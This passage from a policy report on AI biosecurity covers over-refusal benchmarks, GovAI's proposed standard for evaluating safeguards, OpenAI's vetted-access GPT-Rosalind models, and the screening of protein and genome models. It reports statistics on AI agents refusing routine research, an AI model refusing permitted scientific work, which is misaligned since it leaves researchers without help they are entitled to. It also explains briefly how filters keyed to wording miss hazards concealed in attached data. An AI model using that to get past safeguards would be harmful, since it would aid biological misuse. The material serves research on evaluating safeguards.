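The case also shows why reviewers should repeat safeguard tests on each new model. Given the earlier models' perfect record, reviewers could reasonably have assumed that GPT-6.2 Astra would refuse too, but they would have been wrong. SecureBio could recognise 2.1% as a sharp drop because it had results from the same test on those earlier models.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's own tests would have caught the fault before launch without outside review. The successful retest is narrow evidence because it used the task that had exposed the problem. A developer that knows which task its model failed can fix its behaviour there without fixing similar behaviour elsewhere. Retesting with hazardous tasks the developer has not seen would be a better check.

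### What over-refusal costs biologists

BioTIER's harmless prompts are single questions, but much of a biologist's work with AI now consists of long tasks with data files and software, where a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens with 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. It also included 46 fictional tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard. The study gave every task three times to each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent.

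The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, depending on the combination. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards. Developers' filters caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

GPT-5.5 had answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts, so the two tests' results seem to conflict. The likely reason is that many of the routine tasks are practical work with some potential for misuse, closer to BioTIER's middle tier than to its harmless one. A model can therefore answer students' questions and still refuse routine requests from working scientists. Wintermute and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks, and treat the refusal rate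 as a measure of strictness rather than a count of errors.

The combinations that refused more routine research also refused more hazardous tasks (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards mostly respond to the wording of a request. The routine tasks contained many words that a filter might associate with danger, whereas the hazards in the hazardous tasks lay in attached data and became clear only after analysis. The test somewhat exaggerates the safeguards' weakness because the team deliberately kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, and a careless attacker who used such words would be easier to catch.

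Letting the model examine the data might help it recognize hazardous tasks. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they simply received the request. The improvement is small, and filters blocked so many tasks that few remained for the agents to judge.

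Researchers at American Wetware and LatchBio wrote *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. Both companies use AI in biology and would benefit from fewer refusals. In the paper, co-author Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 and says "my daily experience is one of frustration".

Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. The filter includes a safety margin, so it also blocks requests that are very likely harmless. It sends blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 5, and the user may still get an answer, but a weaker one. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

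In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed that margin. It rewrote the filter's rules to exempt more harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. The change mainly helped healthcare professionals and people with questions about health or education. Fable 5 still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

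Over-refusal could also weaken security if it drives people to models with fewer protections. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, as saying that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. One founder's account is weak evidence, and the complaint was not specific to biology. Nobody appears to have measured how much over-refusal has delayed research, although SecureBio plans to study how much refusals of its harmless prompts would hinder real scientists.

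### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

Companies report their safeguards in different ways, so outsiders can't easily tell whose are stronger. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* made seven recommendations, organised around four principles.

| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Make results comparable | Report results on shared tests by type of biological risk, with the rate of wrongful refusals. Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. |
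| Account for how people get access | Judge the safeguards separately for each major version and platform. |
| Treat safeguards as changeable | Explain how protections will strengthen as models provide more uplift, and how new findings will lead to a reassessment. |
| Preserve legitimate science | Offer vetted researchers trusted access as models become more capable, with extra oversight wherever the model's own restrictions are looser. |

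BioTIER provides much of what the first principle requires, since it sorts prompts by risk and counts wrongful refusals. It does not yet measure how easily someone can bypass a safeguard. The July retests support the third principle, because three of the four models had changed substantially within weeks.

Judging safeguards at each level of access, as GovAI recommends, would also make faults like GPT-6.2 Astra's harder to overlook, because developers could not rely on the public version's results alone.

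GovAI also wants evaluators to test more than refusals. Most current tests focus on the model itself and leave out other protections, such as access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI has outlined a framework, which it describes as preliminary, that would cover all of these and combine the results into overall "safeguard levels". These levels would indicate whether a model's protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker.

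A single level would be easier for a regulator or customer to use than a page of scores, but it could hide a weak layer behind a strong one. Developers might also train their models to pass a common test, and if everyone used the same definition of danger, every model might miss the same topics. Marshall and colleagues, who also favour a shared minimum standard, recommend varying the attacks and regularly revising the categories to guard against these problems.

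It may also be too early to decide how much protection is enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) made no claim about the best combination of safeguards, because researchers were still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack. That is a good reason to postpone setting overall safeguard levels, but developers can publish dated results, wrongful refusal rates and separate scores for each version of a model in the meantime.

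## Life-science models offered to research partners

The filters on public models block many of the questions that biologists need answered. OpenAI responded with GPT-Rosalind, a series of life-science models it offers only to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first model as a preview for business customers in the United States, and access has since widened considerably.

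| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 16 April | First GPT-Rosalind model, for approved US businesses |
| May | Biodefence programme begins, with access for selected government teams |
| June | GPT-Rosalind-5.5; approved organisations worldwide become eligible |
| 11 September | Preview ends |
| 30 October | OpenAI publishes its safety report on GPT-Rosalind-6 |

### Vetting in place of refusals

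OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by further training its general-purpose model, GPT-5.5, in the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model is "trained not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", and the primary safeguard is vetting users.

OpenAI also trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. These two aims are compatible only if the model can distinguish malicious requests from advanced research, and a malicious user and a researcher can ask the same question. The system card doesn't report how often the model refuses either kind of request, so outsiders cannot tell how it separates them in practice.

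OpenAI's public models also have automated monitors that can block a dangerous answer before the user sees it. OpenAI did not use real-time blocking for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The company still monitors for misuse, but it may discover a problem only after the user has the answer. It can then stop the user from asking anything else.

Without real-time blocking, the model's trained refusals matter more. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one hazardous task, but OpenAI's filters would have protected the public from this fault. In a model deployed like GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the same fault would have reached users, though only those whom an approved organisation had authorised.

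### How an organisation gets access

OpenAI gives access only to organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper governance and safeguards against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

OpenAI's customer help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, describes how organisations get access to the model. Someone authorised to represent the organisation applies, completes an identity check for the organisation and describes the research and intended use. After OpenAI reviews the application, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorises activation. Approval covers a particular organisation or laboratory, so a university email address does not entitle its holder to use a model approved for another department.

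For applicants outside government, OpenAI also verifies the business and screens it for compliance problems, which should make it harder to gain access through a sham company. Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved work in areas such as public health and biodefence.

OpenAI now divides access into two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses the 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research is for more advanced biology. It includes a version of the 5.5 model and the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research access.

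The tiers let OpenAI give a literature-review team less access than a team that designs proteins. They also make assessment harder, because the 5.5 model now comes with at least two sets of safeguards. OpenAI does not explain on the help page how Discovery's safeguards work, and the system card predates GPT-6 Rosalind Research. The June description of a model without real-time blocking may therefore not apply to every version in use today.

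### What customers must do, and what OpenAI monitors

OpenAI vets the organisation, but the organisation decides which of its staff may use the model. OpenAI requires customers to limit access to authorised people with a legitimate need, give each person no more access than necessary and train new users. Customers must also guard against misuse by insiders and remove access for people who no longer need the model.

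Administrator settings support some of these rules. On Enterprise plans, OpenAI tells administrators to keep the model off by default and turn it on only for a group of approved users. GPT-6 Rosalind Research also starts with a two-week preview in which it is off unless an administrator enables it. Customers may build the model into internal research tools but may not offer it to outsiders through a product or service.

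Delegating these decisions makes sense because an employer knows its scientists better than OpenAI does, but insiders are the hardest threat for this system to stop. The FBI concluded in 2010 that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although a later National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone was not conclusive. Such a laboratory could pass OpenAI's check, and a malicious employee could then pass the laboratory's own check of its staff.

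Monitoring is meant to catch what vetting misses. OpenAI uses automated classifiers, warning signs from accounts and organisations, and information from customers. Specialists review some high-risk activity, where that is possible. OpenAI looks for signs of weapons work, unauthorised access, and use that does not fit the customer's approved purpose, such as a company approved to study cancer drugs asking about an unrelated pathogen. OpenAI could not easily make this last check with an anonymous member of the public.

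How much OpenAI can see depends on how the customer uses the model and what data OpenAI holds. Pharmaceutical companies have good commercial reasons to keep their research private, but strong privacy protections could leave OpenAI with less evidence after an incident. The system card does not explain how OpenAI resolves this conflict.

When OpenAI finds a problem, it can ask the customer for information, monitor more closely, require changes, or restrict or revoke access. It can also act if a customer neglects its security controls, even if nobody has misused the model. The system card gives no results for this process, such as how many applicants OpenAI has rejected or accounts it has investigated. This makes the main safeguard much harder for outsiders to assess than a refusal rate.

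### University laboratories and biodefence projects

OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan is open to US universities and offers participating laboratories free seats. The laboratory's principal investigator or another designated leader applies and then controls who may use the model. The plan does not include access through the API, the interface that lets programmers build a model into their own software. A university with an OpenAI Enterprise agreement applies through that agreement instead.

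The plan gives academics access to a model they might otherwise be unable to afford, but it puts much of the responsibility on one scientist. That person may know everyone in the laboratory well, but have little training in information security and a strong interest in keeping projects moving. The ban on API access limits the risk somewhat, because nobody can use the plan to run the model automatically inside the laboratory's own software.

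OpenAI's biodefence programme, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, offers sponsored access and technical support to developers working on defences against epidemics and deliberate attacks, including early detection, epidemic modelling and screening. Developers from any country can apply. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is developing software that helps DNA-synthesis companies recognise dangerous orders.

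OpenAI is also working with established public institutions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI could help its scientists choose and test medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind in a protein-engineering system, partly to help characterise emerging biological threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which aims to develop vaccines within 100 days of a new threat, also has access.

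These partners have some of the strongest reasons to need a model that does not refuse, since someone developing a treatment for a dangerous virus has to ask about that virus. But misuse will be hardest for OpenAI's monitors to detect in these projects, because a worrying question may fit the customer's approved purpose. For biodefence work, the institution's own supervision probably matters more than OpenAI's.

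### How OpenAI measured usefulness

OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5 on three tests. Labwork Bench, the closest of the three to ordinary laboratory work, measures whether a model can connect a change in a real laboratory procedure with its effect on the experiment. Scientists need this skill to find out why an experiment failed or how to improve it.

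| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Reduction in text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labwork Bench (laboratory procedures) | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% |
| MedChemBench (drug chemistry) | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| GeneBench (long genetics analyses) | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% |

The specialised model improved most on Labwork Bench, where it made about one-sixth fewer mistakes if the score is the share of correct answers. The other two scores rose only slightly, so its main benefit on GeneBench may be reaching a similar answer with less computation. Both models still failed most of the chemistry and genetics problems.

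Labwork Bench uses private data, so the models probably had not seen the answers in training, but outsiders cannot rerun the test. OpenAI does not state in its descriptions how many questions the test contains, so readers cannot judge how much of the 7.4-point gap might be due to chance. A higher score also does not show that scientists get more done with the model.

OpenAI also wrote a broader test, LifeSciBench, which covers six areas, from handling evidence to communicating results. Practising researchers contributed the tasks, and outside experts act as judges. The test gives outsiders a real role in assessing the model's usefulness, but not its safety.

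The April model had also been stronger in some areas than others. OpenAI found that it outperformed GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 research tasks in LABBench2, a public test. It improved most at planning molecular cloning, a standard method of copying pieces of DNA.

### The Dyno Therapeutics comparison

Dyno Therapeutics, the gene-therapy company behind OpenAI's capsid test, helped evaluate the April model on a separate problem, predicting how RNA sequences would behave and generating new ones. The sequences were unpublished, and OpenAI compared the model's results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on generation.

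Taking the best of ten attempts inflates these rankings. Suppose a model were only as good as a typical expert, and its attempts varied as much as the experts' scores did. Its best attempt would typically land at about the 93rd percentile, because ten scores drawn at random from the group have a 50% chance of including one at least that high. The prediction result is only slightly above that level, and the generation result is below it.

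A single model's attempts probably vary less than the work of 57 people, so the calculation underestimates GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's summary does not specify whether the experts could also submit several attempts, which would affect the comparison. The result is reasonable evidence that the model can compete with specialists when somebody can test several of its suggestions and keep the best, but weaker evidence that a scientist could rely on its first suggestion.

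### The risk tests and the High classification

OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 the same four question tests it gives its general models, plus two design tests. It classified the model as High but not Critical. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approved the plan for vetting, monitoring and security as sufficient protection.

The classification was unsurprising because GPT-5.5 was already classified as High. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology troubleshooting. OpenAI attributes GPT-Rosalind-5.5's results partly to a lack of special training in virology or the creation of biological threats. GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses roughly ten times as much computation per answer, outperformed GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in some areas.

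The specialised model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, was not OpenAI's most knowledgeable model in virology. Much of its added risk seems to come from fewer refusals and the lack of real-time blocking, more than from extra knowledge of dangerous subjects. The results also give some reason to think that a developer can make a model more helpful in the laboratory without improving every ability that worries biosecurity specialists.

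OpenAI's thresholds for the two design tests were 50% for picking out the one protein that binds and an 80% win rate over a free program for designing DNA. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short in DNA design. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra three months later, it gave the DNA threshold as 90%. The change would not have altered the verdict on GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but it is another sign that these thresholds are provisional.

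For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI replaced both design tests, so the two models' design scores cannot show whether the series is getting closer to Critical.

### Who produced the evidence

Many organisations contributed to these evaluations, but most of them did not judge whether the model was safe.

| Evidence on GPT-Rosalind | Outside contribution | Who assessed the model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tests of the 5.5 model | Questions from SecureBio, FutureHouse and Gryphon Scientific | OpenAI |
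| Labwork Bench | Industry experts helped with the design of OpenAI's usefulness tests | OpenAI |
| LifeSciBench | Tasks from researchers | Outside experts, for usefulness |
| RNA task for the April model | Evaluation partnership with Dyno Therapeutics | OpenAI and Dyno, for scientific ability |

SecureBio wrote the virology questions, but OpenAI ran them on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and decided what the score meant. SecureBio's name in the table therefore does not mean that it reviewed the model.

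The system card and OpenAI's announcements of the series mention no independent biosafety assessment of any GPT-Rosalind model. One may still exist, since reviewers do some of their work privately. OpenAI says that outside groups test its models before release, but does not say that they tested GPT-Rosalind. Based on what OpenAI has published, the safety case for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 relies on the company's own judgement.

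Outside reviews of the general models cannot fill this gap. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April, but OpenAI then gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 more biological training and made it less likely to refuse requests. SecureBio's results are a useful starting point for estimating the newer model's knowledge, but they are little help in predicting which requests it will fulfill. A comparison of versions with different safeguards, like the one SecureBio made for GPT-6.2 Astra, would be valuable for a model with two tiers of access.

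Partners can also have interests that make them poor substitutes for an independent reviewer. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran the small insulin trial with OpenAI's o1, is also working with the company on protein and catalyst design. Scientists in such collaborations gain deep knowledge of a model but have a reason to want it to succeed.

### Other restricted models

Before GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI developed a biological model called GPT-4b micro with Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, and described it in August 2025. OpenAI started with a small version of GPT-4o and trained it further on protein sequences, biological text and data on protein structures. Researchers used the model to redesign two of the proteins that scientists use to turn adult cells into stem cells. In the laboratory, the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers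 as the natural proteins.

GPT-4b micro was a research project with one company, Retro, so Retro's scientists could work directly with the developers and test the model's designs. GPT-Rosalind has many customers, which makes such close supervision impractical. The laboratory results are stronger evidence of scientific ability than a written test, but they came from an interested party. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had personally invested $180 million in Retro.

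Anthropic restricts access differently, by offering one underlying model as both the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. This simplifies a review, because tests of the model's capabilities should apply to both versions and only the safeguards need separate testing. OpenAI changed both the training and the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind, so a reviewer has to test its capabilities and safeguards again.

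In February 2025, Google invited research organisations to become trusted testers of its AI co-scientist, a restricted-access system of Gemini-based agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. A review of such a system has to cover the agents' combined work, because one agent's harmless suggestion may become more useful after another improves it.

### What a biosafety committee sees

A partner's laboratory may already have its own safety review. In the United States, National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines have long required institutions that receive NIH funding for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA to maintain an institutional biosafety committee. The committee must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution. Many companies set up similar committees voluntarily.

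The committee examines the planned experiment's organisms and genetic material, containment level, facilities and staff training. Some experiments need its approval before they begin, but researchers doing certain lower-risk work need only notify it when they start. These checks can prevent accidents that a model's refusals would not, such as those caused by a well-meaning scientist handling a virus in an unsuitable room.

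Such a committee normally assesses a proposed procedure rather than the AI model, and the procedure may look the same whether a scientist or GPT-Rosalind wrote it. Its members do not usually receive the conversation that produced the procedure, the model's suggestions that the scientist rejected, or the model's record of errors and refusals. The NIH guidelines apply to making and handling biological material, so a project that stays on a computer may never reach the committee.

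OpenAI, by contrast, may be able to examine the conversation, but it cannot see whether the scientist followed the plan, changed it or wore the right protective equipment. Its monitors look for malicious or unauthorised use and may miss an honest but careless experiment. The access criteria in OpenAI's April announcement and in the system card call for good governance but do not mention approval by a biosafety committee. GovAI's proposal that developers demand proof of biosafety standards before granting access would help connect the two reviews.

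In *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence*, Hattab (2026) proposes extending institutional review to the use of AI itself. Hattab adapts an existing three-phase process in which an institution identifies possible dual-use risks, weighs them against the benefits, and decides how to proceed. The institution repeats the review as the work changes, which matters because an AI agent can take a project in a new direction within hours, while a committee may meet once a month. But Hattab acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how much AI adds to the danger, so institutions would have to decide how much extra review is worth the delay.

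### The case for trusted access and GovAI's criticism

OpenAI argues that stronger tools in early research could shorten the 10 to 15 years it usually takes to turn a biological target into an approved US drug. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* also contends that the best way to strengthen biological security is to equip responsible defenders while developing safeguards and evidence.

The case for trusted access is stronger because applying the same filters to everyone works poorly. Agents built on leading models refused up to 74% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, but loosening the public filters to help scientists would also help attackers. Trusted access lets a developer keep strict filters for the public while giving more freedom to a known group of researchers, who have contracts and reputations to lose.

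Under this arrangement, a competent scientist at a small company may struggle to meet the security requirements, and the academic plan excludes universities outside the United States. Scientists without access may turn to open models that have no vetting or monitoring. Wider access would help them, but each new customer adds people who could leak credentials or misuse the model.

GovAI supports trusted access for vetted researchers in principle. In October, it criticized developers for testing these arrangements less consistently than their standard public releases, even though different safeguards can materially change the risk. The first of the five priorities it then set out for developers and European regulators was to evaluate trusted-access deployments.

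This criticism only partly applies to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI published a separate system card for the 5.5 model and repeated its main biological risk tests rather than assuming that the GPT-5.5 results still applied. But those tests measure ability, and the card describes the vetting and monitoring without any evidence of how well they work. GovAI finds the same weakness across the industry, with limited visibility into how developers monitor, escalate and respond to biological risks. It recommends formal procedures for all three, including incident reporting.

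Existing tests could partly evaluate a trusted-access model, which should answer the prompts in BioTIER's middle tier and refuse those in its top tier. Its overall refuse score would then look poor for a public model but would be correct for this group of users. However, the main safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 are OpenAI's ability to reject dishonest applicants and to notice misuse by approved scientists, and a set of prompts cannot test either.

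## Specialised models of proteins and genomes

OpenAI can turn down a laboratory that applies for access to GPT-Rosalind. But most developers of protein and genome models are university groups, and most place no restrictions on who can use their work. Reviewers therefore need different ways to decide which of these models are dangerous, and have fewer ways to limit the harm once a model is public.

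### What the models take in and produce

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and DNA is a chain made from four types of chemical bases, so scientists can write both as strings of letters. Biological AI models learn patterns in these strings, and some also learn from three-dimensional structures or laboratory measurements.

| Model | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | A protein's sequence | Its predicted shape |
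| ProteinMPNN | A protein shape | Sequences likely to fold into it |
| ESM3 | Part of a protein's sequence, shape or function | The missing parts |
| Evo 2 | A stretch of DNA | A score for how natural it looks, or new DNA to follow it |

Researchers often measure what a genome model has learnt by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts the next letter:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of letters and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next letter. A model that gives the four bases equal probability scores 4, and a perfect one scores 1. A low perplexity on one group of organisms means the model has learnt what their DNA usually looks like, but not that DNA written by the model would work in a living thing.

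The output of these models is data, so even a very good one leaves the physical work to its user.

### Why tests written for chatbots do not fit

Most tests that reviewers run on language models depend on the model's ability to hold a conversation. A protein model cannot answer a virology question or refuse a request, and a trial that gave one to novices would mostly measure whether they could install the software. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation, Zakaria (2026) observes that existing safety frameworks rely on content filters and refusals because they were designed for language models.

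Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argue in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that the usual question, whether a model helps someone plan an attack, is ambiguous and hard to extend beyond language models. They would instead ask whether the model meaningfully raises the likelihood of large-scale harm, whatever the user intends. That question also covers accidents, which a test of attack planning would miss.

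Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that language-model agents can already manage initial interactions with biological models, so reviewers cannot assume that these models are too difficult for novices to use.

Results for one biological model also don't reliably predict results for another. Teran reports that the large general-purpose models of biology still generalise badly, particularly when predicting the effects of viral mutations or handling cases unlike their training data. Smaller tools built for one purpose often outperform them. A reviewer who tested only the largest models, as reviewers of chatbots tend to do, could therefore miss the most capable tool for a given task.

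There are also far too many models to test one by one. Zakaria's team found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. Many need only modest computing power and public data, so controls on advanced chips would do little to limit them. Reviewers first need to decide which few to examine closely.

### Lists of capabilities of concern

One way to choose which models to evaluate is to list the most concerning abilities and look for models that have them. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, bases its list on decades of policy on dual-use experiments. Scientists and governments had already agreed on the broad kinds of laboratory work that need extra oversight, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The paper matches each kind of experiment with an AI ability that might speed it up or replace part of it.

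Governments have often regulated dangerous biology through lists of named pathogens. These lists are easy to follow, and Pannu and colleagues think they still work for controlling access to physical organisms. But modern biotechnology can combine parts of different organisms, and a model may be able to help with something that isn't on any list. A list can also make people less watchful for new dangers.

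Pannu and colleagues would start with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic in people or a similar event in animals or plants. A toxin can kill many people but does not spread from person to person. They accept that this priority departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which pays more attention to common accidents with smaller consequences. GovAI's complaint that AI assessments neglect accidents applies here too, at least for smaller accidents.

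When the paper was written, only one of the AI abilities it listed had been fully achieved and scientifically validated, so the list was mostly a guide to what reviewers should watch for. The list also doesn't specify how well a model must perform before anyone should act. This matters because a model that predicts a trait slightly better than chance has the ability only in a technical sense.

Pannu and colleagues also noted that nobody had yet published an independent biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. Researchers have since begun to fill that gap. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests of how well a model captures patterns in sequences and predicts the effects of mutations and the severity of disease. These tests compare a model's predictions with known data,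 so evaluators don't have to prompt the model with questions or make anything in a laboratory.

### Rating tools by ability and availability

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built the Global Risk Index, which covers many more tools in less depth. They defined eight categories of tool, searched for examples, drew up a shortlist, described the landscape, assessed each shortlisted tool and combined the results into a single score. The categories range from protein engineering and vaccine design to predicting how a pathogen interacts with its host.

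The assessors looked at each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and at its maturity and availability. Availability matters because a powerful tool that its developer keeps private is a less urgent problem than a slightly weaker one that anyone can download. The table gives the results for the 57 most advanced tools, combining Zakaria's categories with the counts in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

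| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

At least eight of the 13 Red tools (more than 60%) are open source. This is partly expected, because availability is part of the rating.

A Red rating is a reason to test a tool, but it is far from proof that the tool could help someone cause harm. Zakaria describes the index as a way to choose which tools need deeper assessment, such as interactive or computational tests. A single score can also hide the reason for a rating. Two tools might score the same, one because it is very capable and the other because it is very easy to get, and they would need different responses.

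The index also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the study. RAND is therefore building the Risk Index Observatory, which will use automated searches to find new tools and a specialised language model to screen them before expert review. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will get the details. RAND also plans a calculator for developers that will estimate a model's risk from its characteristics and their release plans. RAND stresses that the estimate will not be a safety certificate, which is sensible because it will depend on what the developer enters.

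### RAND's "if-then" framework

Neither a list nor an index commits anyone to act. Experts told Teran that the field has produced many ways to measure models without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, so the results cannot guide policy. Participants at a 2025 RAND workshop strongly supported rules that tie a concrete trigger to a response agreed in advance, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*.

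RAND published such a framework on 8 December 2026. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon et al., 2026) identifies hazardous capabilities of biological tools, sets a risk threshold for each and matches it with policy responses. Some responses are preparations governments can make before a capability arrives. Berke and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties protections to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules do not allow a near-real-time response to a new hazard.

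For example, a government might decide that if any tool reaches a certain accuracy on an agreed test, public funders will require an outside assessment before grant holders can release similar tools. Everyone would know the rule beforehand, so nobody would have to invent a policy during a scare. Scientists whose tools fell below the threshold could carry on as before.

OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds for their language models that follow similar logic, but each company applies them to its own products. There are more than a thousand specialised tools from 76 countries, and no single body controls them all, so governments and funders would be responsible for most of the responses.

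Timing is the main difficulty. Restricting a tool that crosses a threshold will achieve little if its developer has already published it. The preparations may therefore matter more than the responses afterwards, and there may still be time to make them. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes another RAND report's lead author as saying in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

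Someone also has to measure whether a tool has crossed a threshold, and the evidence will often be the kind of computer benchmark that has misled forecasters about language models. These proposals also come from overlapping groups of experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Pannu and Bloomfield worked on both the list of capabilities and a plan for controlling data, and Berke worked on that plan and the if-then framework.

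### How many models have safeguards

The best survey figures come from *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Epoch AI searched academic databases, used language models to sort about 34,000 candidate papers, and found 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some of the leading general-purpose language models.

Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. The language models account for more than half of the models with safeguards and 60% of those with risk assessments. Among the language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest.

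Epoch AI's percentages imply that only about 17 of the more than 1,100 other models had any safeguard. Of those, about 11 used safety training after the main training, six excluded dangerous data from training, and one filtered requests or results during use. About a dozen had a risk assessment, and about nine were tested for dangerous capabilities. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, had earlier signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate models before release. Not all of them will have released a model since, but evaluation before release has clearly not become normal practice.

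The more than 98% of biological models counted as having no safeguards are not all dangerous. Many do things that nobody would want to restrict, such as predicting whether a drug molecule will bind to its target. Epoch AI also relied on what developers wrote in their papers. It checked by hand every model that appeared to have safeguards, but its software may have missed others, and a developer might have consulted an expert without mentioning it. The survey does not give the share of high-risk models with safeguards, which would be more useful.

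Villalobos and Atanasov reported a similar result from an earlier, smaller Epoch AI dataset in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*. They found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models, though the most capable ones, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts before it announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, and at first let people use the model only through a website. Such precautions are easier for a large company than for a university group with limited funding and pressure to publish.

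### Leaving data out of training

The precaution most specific to biological models is leaving some data out of training. The developers of Evo, an early genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) reports that the developers recognised that the same abilities could help find new treatments or create harmful microorganisms, and called for early discussion among scientists, security experts and policymakers. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 also left out some viral data.

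Leaving the data out weakened the models in the intended area. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. Evo 2 performed poorly when asked to predict how changes affect viruses that infect humans. This is good evidence that a model's abilities depend on its data, at least for now.

The protection has not lasted well after models are made public. Within a few weeks of Evo's release, other scientists had undone the exclusion by training the model further. Pannu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the precaution had done little to reduce real-world risk. Later work on Evo 2 by some of Bloomfield's co-authors also found that further training restored some of the missing ability. The BioRiskEval team concluded that filtering may not stop a determined adversary.

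These studies measured predictions on a computer and did not show that a retrained model could design a working pathogen. A partly restored ability may also be weaker than one learnt from the full data. Excluding data from training does add a step for a casual user, but a reviewer should not treat exclusion as equivalent to a safeguard that stays under the developer's control. A fair test of an open model must include what it can do after further training.

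Excluding data also weakens the model for everyone, including vaccine researchers. Developers have little help in deciding whether the trade-off is worthwhile. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins says that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data pose meaningful risks, so some leading developers make their best guess.

### The case for open release

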